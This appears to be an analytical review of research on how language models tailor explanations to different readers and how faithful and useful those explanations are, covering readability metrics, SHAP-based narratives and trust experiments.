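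Qiu, Rudzicz and Zhu (2024), in *Scenarios and Approaches for Situated Natural Language Explanations*, wrote three reference explanations for each of 100 statements, one per audience, to compare with models' explanations. For "Educational technology can be meaningful", the reference for students mentions enjoyable, personalized learning, the one for teachers mentions automating tasks, and the one for parents mentions helping children study. One score measures how similar a model's explanation is to the reference for the same audience. Another, the matching score, measures whether the model's explanations for the three audiences pair up with the correct references. It equals $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the method assigns to the correct pairing, so lower is better and guessing gives $\ln 3\approx1.10$.

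Prompts that named both the audience and its interests had an average matching score of 1.02, which corresponds to a $p$ of about 0.36, barely above one in three. The formula makes this result look worse than it is, because even an explanation that is clearly closer to its own reference gets a $p$ only slightly above a third. Better evidence comes from prompts that included the reference explanations for the other two audiences as examples. These raised average similarity from 0.63 to 0.77 but improved the matching score only from 1.04 to 1.03. The models had picked up the researchers' writing style much more than what each reader wants.

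GPT-4 and Gemini Pro scored worse than GPT-3.5 because they wrote lists of up to seven points. These lists are a fault only if students, teachers and parents would prefer the short references, which the researchers wrote themselves.

### What a readability formula counts

Many researchers use a readability formula instead. The most popular, the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, estimates the US school grade a reader needs:

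$$\text{grade}=0.39\times\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}}+11.8\times\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}-15.59.$$

Take the faithful explanation for the heart patient: "Your age tipped the result. A man in his forties with the same test results would have got a 'no'." It has 20 words, 2 sentences and 23 syllables, so its grade is

$$0.39\times10+11.8\times1.15-15.59\approx1.9.$$

According to the formula, a seven-year-old could read it. The unfaithful explanation that blames chest pain gets a similar grade of 3.0, which is unsurprising because the formula wasn't designed to detect falsehoods. But it also fails to detect difficulty. The particle physics sentence "The gauge field gains mass when the vev breaks the group", where "vev" is short for "vacuum expectation value", gets a grade of 0.5 because every word has one syllable. Shuffling the words within a sentence also wouldn't change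 its grade.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) compared eight readability measures with people's judgements of plain-language summaries. Most of the measures, including Flesch-Kincaid, correlated poorly with those judgements. Language models did better as judges, with a correlation of 0.56 for the best. *Readability Reconsidered* (2025) reports the same advantage across five datasets, though even the best models were far from perfect agreement with people. One reason the formulas do poorly is that they count an unexplained abbreviation such as "QE" as just a short word. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), readers most often stumbled on strings of nouns, specialist terms and unexplained abbreviations, such as "sentence-level QE system".

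These limits apply to an influential early study, *Know Your Audience* (Rooein, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2023), which had four models answer 100 science questions for readers of different ages and levels of schooling. It scored the answers for reading ease, which uses the same counts as the grade level but gives higher numbers to easier text. Only about 15% of answers fell in the recommended range for their audience. ChatGPT's answers averaged 17.6 for fifth graders and 17.2 for college graduates, and text with either score is suitable only for graduates.

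Rooein and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict the intended audience from the text. It distinguished answers for children from answers for adults almost perfectly, but failed on finer distinctions, such as between sixth and seventh grade. ChatGPT's average reading ease was 17.0 for both children and adults, so the answers must have differed in ways the reading-ease formula doesn't measure.

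### Three levels of schooling

In *ELI-WHY*, Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) showed tailored explanations to people. They used GPT-4 to generate "why" questions, such as why countries have flags, and kept 13,392 after filtering. Models then explained the answers to adults whose education had ended at elementary school, high school or graduate school.

In the first of two studies, participants acted as educators. They read GPT-4's explanations for 400 of the questions, without knowing the intended level, and chose the level each one suited. The majority of three participants chose the intended level about 50% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. They placed most explanations at high school level.

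For comparison, the researchers searched the web for suitable explanations of 40 questions. They looked in research papers for the graduate level and in "Explain Like I'm Five", a forum for simple explanations, for the elementary level. Participants matched 79% of these 120 explanations to the intended level, compared with 50% of GPT-4's. The sample is small, but a gap of 29 points is too large to put down to chance. The researchers did have an easier task, since they chose texts already written for a known audience, while GPT-4 had to write three versions from scratch. The version of GPT-4 also dates from June 2023, so its 50% result is weak evidence about current models.

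In the second study, participants judged explanations as learners. Each read a randomly chosen explanation and said whether it introduced a new concept. Those who found nothing new got a more advanced version. The others said whether the concept connected to something they already knew, and got a simpler version if it didn't. An explanation counted as informative if it was both new and connected. The web explanations were about 20% more informative than GPT-4's, in relative terms, even though the researchers used only GPT-4 explanations that the educators had placed at the right level.

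GPT-4 did worst with physics graduates, who found an informative explanation at their own level for only 19% of questions. This was partly because Joshi and colleagues had removed specialized questions, leaving ones such as why the sky is blue, which a physicist can already answer. But the web explanations did better on the same questions. Neither study tested whether anyone understood the answer.

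Readability scores suggest that GPT-4 adjusted its text in the right direction but left the elementary school version too hard. Average reading ease was 54 for elementary school, 46 for high school and 35 for graduate school, but 54 is in the range that Rooein and colleagues' table gives for grades 10 to 12. Much of the adjustment was in length. The average number of sentences nearly doubled between the lowest and highest levels, from 4.6 to 8.5, while the average sentence grew only from 18 words to 20.

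### A slider with five settings

A single explanation from a model may not suit its reader's needs. In *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, Panigrahi and August (2026) had a model write five versions and let readers switch between them with a slider. Sixteen people, mostly with science backgrounds, explored unfamiliar scientific topics with the slider and with an ordinary chatbot. Thirteen liked the slider's flexibility. Seven typed instructions to the ordinary chatbot about how complex its answers should be, including four who hadn't yet seen the slider.

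The slider is useful because readers know things about themselves that a model doesn't. A professor may want a simple definition of a term from their own field, and a beginner may want more detail after understanding the first version. But a slider works only if its levels differ, and ten of the sixteen participants said the levels should be more distinct.

Panigrahi and August therefore tested five model configurations on 98 scientific queries. Each configuration wrote versions for a college student, a junior PhD student, a senior PhD student, a postdoctoral researcher and a senior researcher. Each version was supposed to contain more jargon (words outside a list of 3,000 familiar ones), more separate facts and more text than the one before. The researchers also ran the test with a wider range of readers: a child, a teenager, a college student, a graduate student and an expert. For each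 measure, the table shows the percentage of queries for which it rose at all four steps between readers.

| Configuration | Jargon, student to senior researcher | Jargon, child to expert | Facts, student to senior researcher | Facts, child to expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5% | 18% | 32% | 51% |
| GPT-5 mini | 13% | 27% | 14% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33% | 60% | 43% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking | 46% | 80% | 33% | 41% |
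| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18% | 47% | 24% | 37% |

Length was much more reliable. It rose at every step for 77–100% of queries with the academic readers and 94–100% with the wider range.

Panigrahi and August describe GPT-5.1's 51% as close to chance, but five versions in random order would rise at every step only 0.8% of the time (1 in 120). Even the weakest result in the table is well above that. The models can clearly tell the levels apart to some extent, but not consistently enough for a reader to trust every setting on the slider.

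The results also depend on how the readers are labelled. GPT-5.1 used more jargon for a junior PhD student than for a college student in 95% of queries, but more for a senior researcher than for a postdoctoral researcher in only 28%. It isn't obvious how a human expert would write differently for those last two readers. With the wider range, Claude's best result for jargon rose from 46% to 80%, so three or four clearly different settings might serve readers better than five.

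Longer text isn't necessarily more advanced. In one case, Claude's version for a more expert reader was longer because it explained an unusual term in simple language. Someone who moved the slider up for more depth would have got a more basic explanation.

### Guessing from who the reader is

A model can also misjudge what a reader wants even when the reader has said so exactly. *I Am Not a Kiddo!* (Upadhyay, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes a request to derive the Black-Scholes equation, which is used to price stock options, with a particular mathematical method. Given the request alone, a model wrote out the full derivation. When the same user had first asked about settings for JAWS, a screen reader for blind people, the model left out every equation, compared options to insurance and offered to go through the mathematics if asked. The user had not asked for anything simpler, and screen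 readers can read properly formatted equations aloud.

The answer's density of mathematical notation fell from 8.4 to 0.2, but the answer's grade level fell only from 14.2 to 11.8, so a readability formula would show a modest gain in clarity.

Upadhyay and colleagues tested five open models for the same effect, using 500 questions from ten fields and 26 ways of disclosing a disability, such as "I use a wheelchair for mobility." Disclosure lowered the average grade level of the answers by 0.86. The grade level hardly changed in physics, where answers lost the most notation. People who compared pairs of answers preferred the one given without the disclosure 82% of the time.

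The study's main index of lost content averaged 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1, but this figure is hard to interpret because the index counts losses and ignores gains. Even two answers to an identical prompt would score above zero, since models word their answers differently each time, and the researchers didn't measure how high that score would be. The drop in grade level is better evidence of a real effect because grade levels can rise as well as fall. Some of that drop may still come from having an earlier conversation on any topic, since disclosures in a previous message had larger effects than disclosures in a single sentence before the question.

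The answers changed least in medicine. For example, a model's explanation of how a type of blood pressure drug works was equally technical for a user who had mentioned coding by voice.

### Newer models and patients

By default, some newer models write at a level too hard for many patients. Barone, Di Serio and colleagues (2026), in *Can "AI" be a Doctor?*, compared models' answers to 50 medical questions with expert-written answers from US government health websites. The experts' answers had an average grade level of 11.5, compared with 14.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 16.9 for GPT-5. GPT-5's average fell to 10.0 when it was asked to write with empathy, and its rewrites of the experts' answers averaged 10.3. The ChatGPT of 2023, by contrast, had barely adjusted its writing when asked to write for a particular reader.

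Patients rated the experts' original answers 2.1 out of 5 for comprehensibility and the models' rewrites between 4.4 and 4.6. Medical experts gave the originals 5.0 for accuracy and four of the five models' rewrites between 4.0 and 4.5. A single low mark could account for the lower accuracy scores, since their spread is what two ratings per version would produce. They are therefore weak evidence that making the answers clearer made them less accurate. The patients' scores measure how clear the answers seemed, not how much the patients understood.

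*DischargeBench* (2026) tests models that explain hospital discharge instructions to simulated patients. The target reading level is grade 6 to 8. Open models from the Qwen3 and MedGemma families met it, while GPT-5.5 came close at grade 8.5 and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini wrote at grade 10.6. However, the smallest MedGemma model had the lowest clarity score, 3.9 out of 5, and every GPT-5 model scored at least 4.87, so a developer who chose a model by grade level could have picked the least clear one.

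### Steering a model towards a group

Besides describing the reader in a prompt, researchers can adjust a model's internal activity while it writes. In *Attribute-Based Activation Steering of LLMs for Group-Specific Explanation Generation*, Fichtel, Prange and Wachsmuth (2026) did this for eleven groups, including biologists, philosophers and game developers. They collected answers from each group's forum on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and had a language model list traits of the writers' style and knowledge. For game developers, one trait might be including code snippets.

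For each of a group's most typical traits, the researchers gave the explaining model one sentence that states the trait and another that denies it. They recorded the internal activity for each, $a_j^{+}$ and $a_j^{-}$, and combined the differences into a steering vector:

$$s=\sum_j w_j\,(a_j^{+}-a_j^{-}),\qquad \hat a=a+\lambda s.$$

The weight $w_j$ is larger for more typical traits, $a$ is the model's ordinary activity while it writes the explanation, $\hat a$ is the adjusted activity, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the adjustment. The model needs no further training.

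Nine experts, three each from biology, philosophy and game development, used a scale of 1 to 5 to rate explanations that a small Qwen model wrote for their own group.

| Method | Tailored to the group | Plausible | Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that names the group | 3.12 | 4.56 | 4.03 |
| Earlier steering method | 3.46 | 2.75 | 2.70 |
| Steering by traits, which the prompt also lists | 4.17 | 3.87 | 3.64 |

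Steering by traits produced the best-tailored explanations, but the experts found the plain prompt's explanations more helpful on average. The experts often disagreed with each other, and helpfulness didn't differ significantly on the science questions.

Tailoring an explanation to its reader doesn't always help. In one example, the reader is a game developer who asks how DNA works. With the plain prompt, the model described the double helix, the four bases and how cells use them to make proteins, and added a line about games. The earlier steering method produced computer code for a "DNA" class. Steering by traits produced a paragraph that compared DNA to a game's code and then gave advice about commenting code, without mentioning bases or proteins. A game developer who asks about DNA presumably wants to learn some biology, and it is hard to tell from their profession what they don't know.

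Steering also lowered an automatic factuality score, the share of an explanation's claims that a Wikipedia article on the topic supports. The score was 0.32 with the plain prompt, 0.23 with steering by traits, and 0.13 with the earlier method. The score overstates errors because a comparison between genes and game functions counts as unsupported even if it is fair.

### What simplification loses

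When a model simplifies an existing text, researchers can compare the result with the original to see what was lost. *Making Knowledge Accessible* (2025) summarizes earlier research as finding a persistent trade-off, in which making text easier often introduces factual errors, shifts in meaning and omissions. These problems tend to grow with the amount of simplification. In *CEFR-oriented Russian Text Simplification Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model rewrote texts for language learners at set levels and hit the target level in 45 of 60 cases. Rewrites for lower levels were less similar in meaning to the originals, especially for scientific texts.

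*LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues at Google, 2025) describes a check that shows what a simplified text has lost, which a similarity score doesn't. A language model splits the original into separate claims and looks for each one in the simplified version. The simplified version loses 2 points for a missing claim, 1 for a claim that has become less specific, and 4 for a claim that has become false. For instance, an explanation of a lung cancer calculator would lose 2 points for omitting the 6% risk, and presumably 1 for calling it "a small risk". Another model revised the simplification instructions over 824 rounds to make the text easier to read and reduce these errors.

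The researchers then tested the simplified texts on 4,563 people without a background in the subject. Participants read original or simplified extracts and answered multiple-choice questions about them. Simplification raised the share of correct answers from 44.3% to 48.2%. The gain was 14.6 percentage points for biomedical articles and much smaller for other texts. The researchers had written the questions without seeing the simplified texts, so readers of a version that left out the relevant fact would have been at a disadvantage. But each text had only two questions, so many omissions could have gone unnoticed.

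Readers of the simplified texts were also more confident, including in biology and in literature and philosophy, where Guidroz and colleagues highlight no gain in correct answers. Similarly, students who read GPT-4's explanations in Hong and Roth's prediction experiment became much more confident but hardly more accurate.

Text can be made easier to read without becoming less accurate. *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* (2025) describes a competition in which systems rewrote biomedical abstracts for the public. Judges who didn't know who wrote each version gave the best system's rewrites higher average scores for accuracy and completeness than those by biomedical experts. Like Google's system, the best system worked from an original text whose content it was supposed to preserve, which may be why both did better than the earlier research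 suggests.

A model can also simplify its own explanation by starting from a longer version. If the longer version is wrong about the model's decision, a simplification that repeats the error loses no points under Guidroz and colleagues' scheme.

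## Putting another system's decision into words for different readers

When a language model only puts a separate program's prediction into words, researchers can compare the explanation with a record of what drove the prediction. For example, if a feature attribution shows that a patient's age raised the program's estimate, a letter that attributes the increase to his blood pressure instead is wrong. Researchers can detect this error without examining the language model's internals. They can also give the same letter to patients or doctors to measure how well it suits each audience.

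### From three numbers to a sentence

Suppose a program estimates the probability of heart disease from three features, and its average estimate is 40%. For one patient, the SHAP values in percentage points are:

| Feature | The patient's value | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 65 | +24 |
| ST segment | Flat | +10 |
| Resting blood pressure | 120 mmHg | −6 |

SHAP values add up to the difference between the average estimate and the estimate for this patient, so this patient's estimate is 40 + 24 + 10 − 6 = 68%.

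An accurate sentence for a clinician might be: "The model estimates a 68% probability of heart disease (average 40%), raised by age 65 (+24) and a flat ST segment (+10) and lowered by a resting blood pressure of 120 mmHg (−6)." For the patient, it might be: "The program rated your risk as higher than average, mostly because of your age. Your normal blood pressure lowered it a little."

This version reads better than either: "At 65 your arteries have stiffened, and the strain on your heart shows in your heart trace, so the program rated your risk as high." It names two features that did raise the estimate, in the right order. But nobody measured the patient's arteries, and the SHAP values don't show that his age affected his heart trace. The patient could easily conclude from this explanation that the program had found damage.

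*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) distinguishes descriptions, which restate the attribution scores, from narratives, which include cause-and-effect links between the features and the decision. SHAP values can support a link between a feature and the program's estimate, but they can't support links between features or between a feature and the disease, and a good narrative tends to need both.

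### XAIStories

In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write narratives about predictions such as whether a student would pass mathematics or a loan applicant was creditworthy. They gave GPT-4 each feature's value and SHAP value, the prediction, and whether it was correct. They asked for a plausible, fluent story of at most eight sentences that used the largest SHAP values and ended with a summary.

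Over 90% of the general audience found the narratives convincing. But these readers saw only the narrative and an overview of the features, so they couldn't tell whether the narrative matched the SHAP values. Data scientists did see the values, and 83% said they were likely to use the narratives to explain predictions to a general audience.

The researchers also tested comprehension by having participants play a bank employee and answer questions about credit decisions, sometimes with a narrative and sometimes with a chart of SHAP values. For instance, participants chose the best one-sentence summary of a decision, or said how changes in two features would probably affect it. They answered correctly significantly more often with the narratives. This is much better evidence than the approval ratings, although a narrative that ends with a summary makes the summary question easier. Many people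 also find SHAP charts hard to read, so a plain list of reasons might have helped as much as the narratives did.

Martens and colleagues tried a second kind of narrative for misclassified photographs. They blurred one part of a photograph at a time until the program's answer changed, then had GPT-4 explain the original mistake. More than 75% of participants found GPT-4's narrative at least as convincing as their own. But the blurring shows only which part of the picture mattered, so GPT-4's explanation of why it mattered was a guess.

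### Checking the prose

*Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that checks its own narratives. One component, the Narrator, uses GPT-4o to turn SHAP values into prose. For example, a value of 16,382.07 for a house's living area becomes a statement that the space adds about $16,400 to the predicted price. Users write three to five sample narratives in the style they want, and the Narrator imitates them.

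The other component, the Grader, scores each narrative for accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. Fluency here means how well the narrative matches the samples. The conciseness score is based on a word count, and GPT-4o scores the other three. If a narrative scores too low, the software can show the reader a chart instead.

Zytek and colleagues tested the accuracy scoring on 50 narratives, 16 of which contained a wrong number or a reversed direction. At first, the Grader regularly missed reversed directions when the numbers were right. In the heart disease example, it might have passed a narrative that wrongly said a blood pressure of 120 raised the patient's risk. It also failed accurate narratives that left out some values. The researchers added instructions to address both problems and had GPT-4o reason before grading. They report that the Narrator can score highly on all four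 measures, especially with good examples to imitate, but that scoring remains difficult in complex domains.

Imitation can also introduce errors. One sample narrative, explaining a prediction that a student will fail, adds that "male students tend to be more likely to fail". The SHAP value shows only that being male lowered this student's estimated chance of passing. A Narrator that copies the style may add similar generalizations.

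*How good is my story?* (2024) describes a check in which a second language model extracts the claims from a narrative so they can be compared with the SHAP table. Some claims, such as the one about stiffened arteries, go beyond the table. For these, the paper explores measures such as perplexity, which is how improbable a text is under a language model. But a common belief about ageing has low perplexity whether or not it is related to the program's estimate.

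Eidt and Feldhus (2026), in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, used a similar check on explanations that a second model had written of a language model's feature attributions. Between 87% and 92% of the claims passed, depending on the attribution method. Passing didn't always require evidence from the data. In a related analysis of the model's layers, the checker accepted one claim because it reflected "a well-established general principle". The principle may well be right about language models in general, but it doesn't show what happened in this case.

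### One prediction for three audiences

*Who Are You Explaining To?* (Musicco, Lombardi et al., 2026) introduces XstrAI, a system that produces separate texts for clinicians, patients and data scientists. All three texts start from the same fixed record of a prediction and its SHAP values. One language model plans what to emphasize for the audience, another writes the text, and a third reviews it for accuracy, safety and fit. The reviewer can send a text back up to twice.

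In one case, the reviewer rejected an explanation for a patient the program had classed as likely to have a stroke. The explanation listed hypertension and gender among the reasons, although both had lowered the estimated risk.

To measure accuracy, the researchers extracted the claims from each finished text and compared them with the record. They checked whether the text gave the right value and direction of effect for each feature, and whether it kept the features in order of importance. The table shows the scores when a language model extracted the claims, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. It also includes scores for a single prompt that asks the same writing model to address a patient, and for a version of Explingo that the researchers rebuilt with open models.

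| Text | Values | Directions | Order | US school grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XstrAI, for clinicians | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 17.1 |
| XstrAI, for data scientists | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.988 | 15.7 |
| XstrAI, for patients | 0.000 | 0.698 | 0.789 | 12.1 |
| Single prompt, for patients | 0.782 | 0.992 | 0.961 | 12.8 |
| Explingo, for any reader | 0.994 | 0.999 | 0.871 | 15.4 |

XstrAI's texts for patients score zero on values because the system deliberately omits the values. The lower score for order is also partly intentional. XstrAI moves features that a patient could change, such as body mass index, up by an average of 0.6 places, and moves features such as age down by 0.3. This order helps patients who want to know what to work on, but it could mislead those who want to know what decided the result.

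Neither choice explains why the score for directions is only 0.70, when a single prompt scored 0.99. Perhaps many of the texts mention a feature without making clear whether it raised or lowered the estimate. Even so, a patient who reads that the program "considered" his blood pressure can't tell that it counted in his favour.

The scores also depend on how the researchers extract the claims. A rule-based extractor, which looks for numbers and phrases such as "positive contribution", gave Explingo 0.075 for directions on the same texts that scored 0.999 in the table. A language model could apparently identify the directions in Explingo's prose even though it didn't use the phrases the rules look for.

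Fifteen people rated XstrAI's texts, five from each audience, with lay people standing in for patients. On a five-point scale, clinicians rated their understanding of the factors behind the prediction at 4.7, and lay people rated theirs at 4.2. Lay people gave lower ratings for usefulness (3.5) and trust (3.0). The groups were tiny, and nobody rated a competing system's texts for comparison.

### Recognizing the intended reader

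Musicco and colleagues also tested whether three other language models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1) could identify the intended audience of XstrAI's texts. Each model received the three texts about a case in random order and matched them to the three audiences. All three models matched every text correctly in all 208 cases. Random guessing would match a whole set correctly one time in six.

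People did much worse in a study of task plans. In *Mind the Prompt*, Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues (2026) had a language model explain plans that a separate program had made for teams of robots and people. Each explanation was meant for one of three audiences: AI experts, experts in finance or administration, or non-experts. Five computer science academics read 72 of the explanations and judged which audience each was for. They were right 49.8% of the time for plans set on a building site and 62.4% for plans set on a farm, compared with 33% for guessing.

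These two tests don't show that models are better than people at judging audience fit. Models matched only XstrAI's texts and people matched only the task-plan explanations, and the tests differed in other ways that could account for most of the gap.

The models had an easier task than the academics because they could compare three texts about the same case, while the academics classified each explanation separately. XstrAI's texts for patients have an average grade level of 12, so one might pass for a professional document by itself, but it is clearly the simplest next to texts at grades 16 and 17. A judge who recognizes two of the texts can also identify the third by elimination. The academics could also answer "unsure", which they did about 11% of the time.

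XstrAI's texts also contain much clearer clues to their intended reader. Those for patients give no feature values, and those for data scientists are full of SHAP terminology, so a judge could match them without considering what either reader needs. Vázquez and colleagues combined every audience with every tone, length and format, so some explanations for AI experts were short and casual, and some for non-experts were long and formal. Their prompt also required every explanation to describe the "Pareto front" (the set of plans with the best trade-offs between cost and chance of success).

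The academics recognized only 37% of the non-expert explanations for the building site and 23% of those for the farm, but 90% of the farm explanations for AI experts. Vázquez and colleagues suggest that the technical vocabulary made all the explanations look as if they were for experts. They also note that none of the academics had a background in finance.

The kind of judge may still affect the results. Models don't get tired after 50 similar texts, and five academics are too few to represent people in general. Having both kinds of judge assess both sets of texts under the same rules would show how much of the gap is due to each factor.

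Recognizing the intended reader is also easier than judging what serves that reader. When Musicco and colleagues had the same three models rank texts from 14 system configurations, the models largely agreed on which were best for patients (agreement scores of 0.82 to 0.87 out of 1) but agreed much less on which were best for clinicians (0.34 to 0.45). XstrAI ranked first for both audiences but third for data scientists, behind two single prompts.

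### Invented viewing histories

In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) compared language models with people as judges of the same texts. They used a film recommender that finds each suggestion by following a chain of links, such as from *Interstellar*, which the user has watched, through the genre "drama film" to *Dark Water*. A language model wrote explanations of the recommendations, using prompts with different amounts of information.

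When the prompt included the chain, the explanation used it. When the prompt included only the films the user had watched, the model connected some of them to the recommendation, but it was guessing at the recommender's reason. When the prompt contained neither, the model invented a viewing history or a favourite genre. Two other models did the same.

Whenever the model had the chain, it ignored the viewing history. This is the right behavior for faithfulness, because the chain is how the recommender reached the film, though the researchers count it as a limitation.

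In a study with 216 people, the highest-rated explanations came from a prompt that described the user as a lay person and asked for transparency, but gave the model no information about the user's tastes or how the recommender worked. These explanations averaged 3.63 out of 5 across six qualities, including transparency and satisfaction. Explanations based on the chain alone scored lowest, at 3.12.

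This doesn't mean that people prefer invented explanations, because the explanations based on the chain were about one sentence long, and both people and models generally rated longer explanations higher. Participants were also rating recommendations for someone else, so they were less likely to notice a mistake than the actual user. Still, the result shows that high ratings are not evidence that an explanation is true.

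Fourteen language models also rated the explanations and put those based on the chain last. Even the model closest to the human ratings, Grok 4.1 Fast, matched people's rankings only moderately, with a correlation of 0.41. But people hardly agreed with each other, so there was little consensus for a model to match. Wardatzky and colleagues suggest using large models to narrow down the options before testing them on people, and checking facts separately. A film service could easily check the facts because it has records of what its users have watched.

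### Feeling that one understands

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people seven visualizations of how various programs make predictions, including SHAP charts and a heat map of a faulty circuit board. Each person saw them with and without an explanation by GPT-5.6 Sol. On five-point scales, the explanations raised perceived understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 and perceived trust by 0.26 points. Perceived understanding rose for all seven visualizations, and people who seldom used such tools gained the most.

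The study measured each outcome with a single statement that participants agreed or disagreed with, such as "I understand how the model works". It did not test whether they could read the chart or predict what the program would do. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation that sounds logical may create an illusion of understanding.

The explanations may also have raised trust without helping anyone understand. The circuit board explanation mentions that heat maps like this increased inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%, which is a reason to trust the system even for someone who can't interpret the heat map. Participants spent only about 5% longer on each page with an explanation, a difference that could be due to chance. The circuit board explanation has nearly 200 words, so people either skimmed it or saved time they would otherwise have spent puzzling over the picture.

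Measuring comprehension requires questions with right answers, as in the credit study by Martens and colleagues, and a comparison group that answers without the explanations. Eidt and Feldhus asked 18 computer science students such questions, and even the novices averaged 95%. But all the students had the explanations, so the questions may have been easy. Measuring comprehension matters in practice because narratives can make people follow both right and wrong predictions more often, as Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) found in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*.

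### Only as faithful as the attributions

As Truss and colleagues point out for visualizations, even an accurate text can mislead if what it describes misrepresents the program.

Suppose a program gives a patient a 100% risk if he is over 60 and has an abnormal heart trace, and 0% otherwise. Compared with a younger man whose trace is normal, neither feature raises the estimate alone, but together they raise it by 100 points. Age adds nothing by itself and 100 points once the trace is included, and its Shapley value is the average of the two:

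$$\phi_{\text{age}}=\tfrac12(0-0)+\tfrac12(100-0)=50,$$

and the trace also gets 50.

A letter telling the patient that his age and his heart trace each contributed half of the result would match the SHAP values exactly. But he might conclude that a normal trace would have halved his risk, when it would have reduced it to zero. Running the program again with a normal trace would reveal this error, but comparing the letter with the SHAP values could not.

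## Experiments on what readers do with explanations

A patient who gets a letter explaining why a program flagged him might book a scan, ask for a second opinion or ignore the letter. The best choice depends partly on whether the program is right, and he usually has to choose before anyone knows. Researchers imitate this situation by showing people a system's answers, some right and some wrong, and recording which ones they accept.

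### Why agreement is a poor measure

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) takes from research on automation the distinction between trust, which is an attitude, and reliance, which is a behavior. The two don't always change together. In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 people used an interface that matches the claims in a model's answer with evidence from scholarly papers. They reported trusting the model less than with an ordinary interface, but their reliance on its answers didn't change significantly.

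Knowing how often people agree with a system isn't enough to tell whether they benefit from it. Suppose a share $p$ of the system's answers are right, and a reader accepts a share $a$ of the right answers and a share $b$ of the wrong ones. Then

$$\text{agreement}=pa+(1-p)b,\qquad \text{correct judgements}=pa+(1-p)(1-b).$$

If an explanation raises both $a$ and $b$ by 10 percentage points, agreement always rises by 10 points. The share of correct judgements rises by 8 points if the system is right 90% of the time, stays the same if it is right half the time, and falls if it is usually wrong. An explanation helps people tell right answers from wrong ones only if it widens the gap between $a$ and $b$.

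*LLM4Trust* (2026) reports only overall gains from explanations. In the study, 20 volunteers answered 12 questions that involved judging trustworthiness, with and without a model's explanations. Explanations raised their accuracy by 29% and their confidence by 25%. If the model was usually right, the volunteers might have gained just by following it more often, and the averages don't show how they did when it was wrong.

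### Exam problems with half the answers wrong

Palod and colleagues recruited high school graduates to judge whether answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam were correct. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each saw eight answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a fixed payment plus 25 cents for every correct judgement.

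The researchers divided the participants into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other four also saw either R1's chain of thought, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against the answer. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments.

The paper's main measure is false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. People who saw only the answer accepted 57.3% of all answers, and 47.3% of the answers they accepted were wrong. Since half of all the answers were wrong, they accepted

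$$\frac{0.573\times0.473}{0.5}\approx54.2\%$$

of the wrong answers. The table gives the same figure for each group.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.1% |
| Chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.5% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 57.5% |
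| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

In Palod and colleagues' figures, every kind of explanation lowered false trust compared with the answer alone. This contradicts their statement that chains of thought and one-sided arguments "significantly increased false trust." People who read the chain of thought accepted almost exactly the same share of wrong answers as people who saw only the answer. Only the one-sided argument raised that share, by about four points.

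The paper also describes arguments for and against an answer as the only condition that genuinely helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. But the gap between acceptance rates for right and wrong answers was 21 points with either these arguments or the chain of thought, compared with 6 points with the answer alone. Readers of the chain of thought accepted more answers of both kinds than readers of the arguments did.

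Whether the chain of thought or arguments for and against help people judge answers better depends on how often the system is right. If R1 was right 90% of the time and people still accepted right and wrong answers at the rates measured in the experiment, about 72% of their judgements would be correct with the chain of thought and 66% with arguments for and against. If R1 was right only a quarter of the time, 53% would be correct with the chain of thought and 57% with the arguments. Accepting a wrong answer may also do much more harm than rejecting a right one, for instance when the question is about a drug dose.

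All of these differences are uncertain. Each figure for wrong answers rests on about 100 judgements, so its margin of error is roughly 10 points either way. The significance tests compare each of the other conditions with the one that showed arguments for and against, so none tests whether a chain of thought or a one-sided argument did worse than no explanation. Two of the twelve tests on people's judgements were significant. Compared with people who saw both sides, people who saw only the answer judged fewer answers correctly (p = 0.032), and people who saw the one-sided argument accepted more wrong answers (p = 0.017).

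If there were no real differences, twelve independent tests would still have a 46% chance of producing at least one significant result, and the researchers report no correction for this. The advantage of hearing both sides is plausible but needs to be tested in a larger experiment.

The arguments against an answer weren't necessarily good, either. In the paper's example, R1 correctly solves an integral, and the case against its answer mostly lists mistakes that someone could have made, such as forgetting a factor of one half, without identifying any that R1 did make. A reader who can't check the working may learn only that the problem is easy to get wrong.

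Participants also said whether the text helped them understand how the model reached its answer. For the one-sided argument, 83% of responses were yes, compared with 56.5% for the chain of thought. People found the one-sided argument the most informative text about R1's reasoning, even though a different model, V3, had written it to support R1's answer.

### How much the reader already knows

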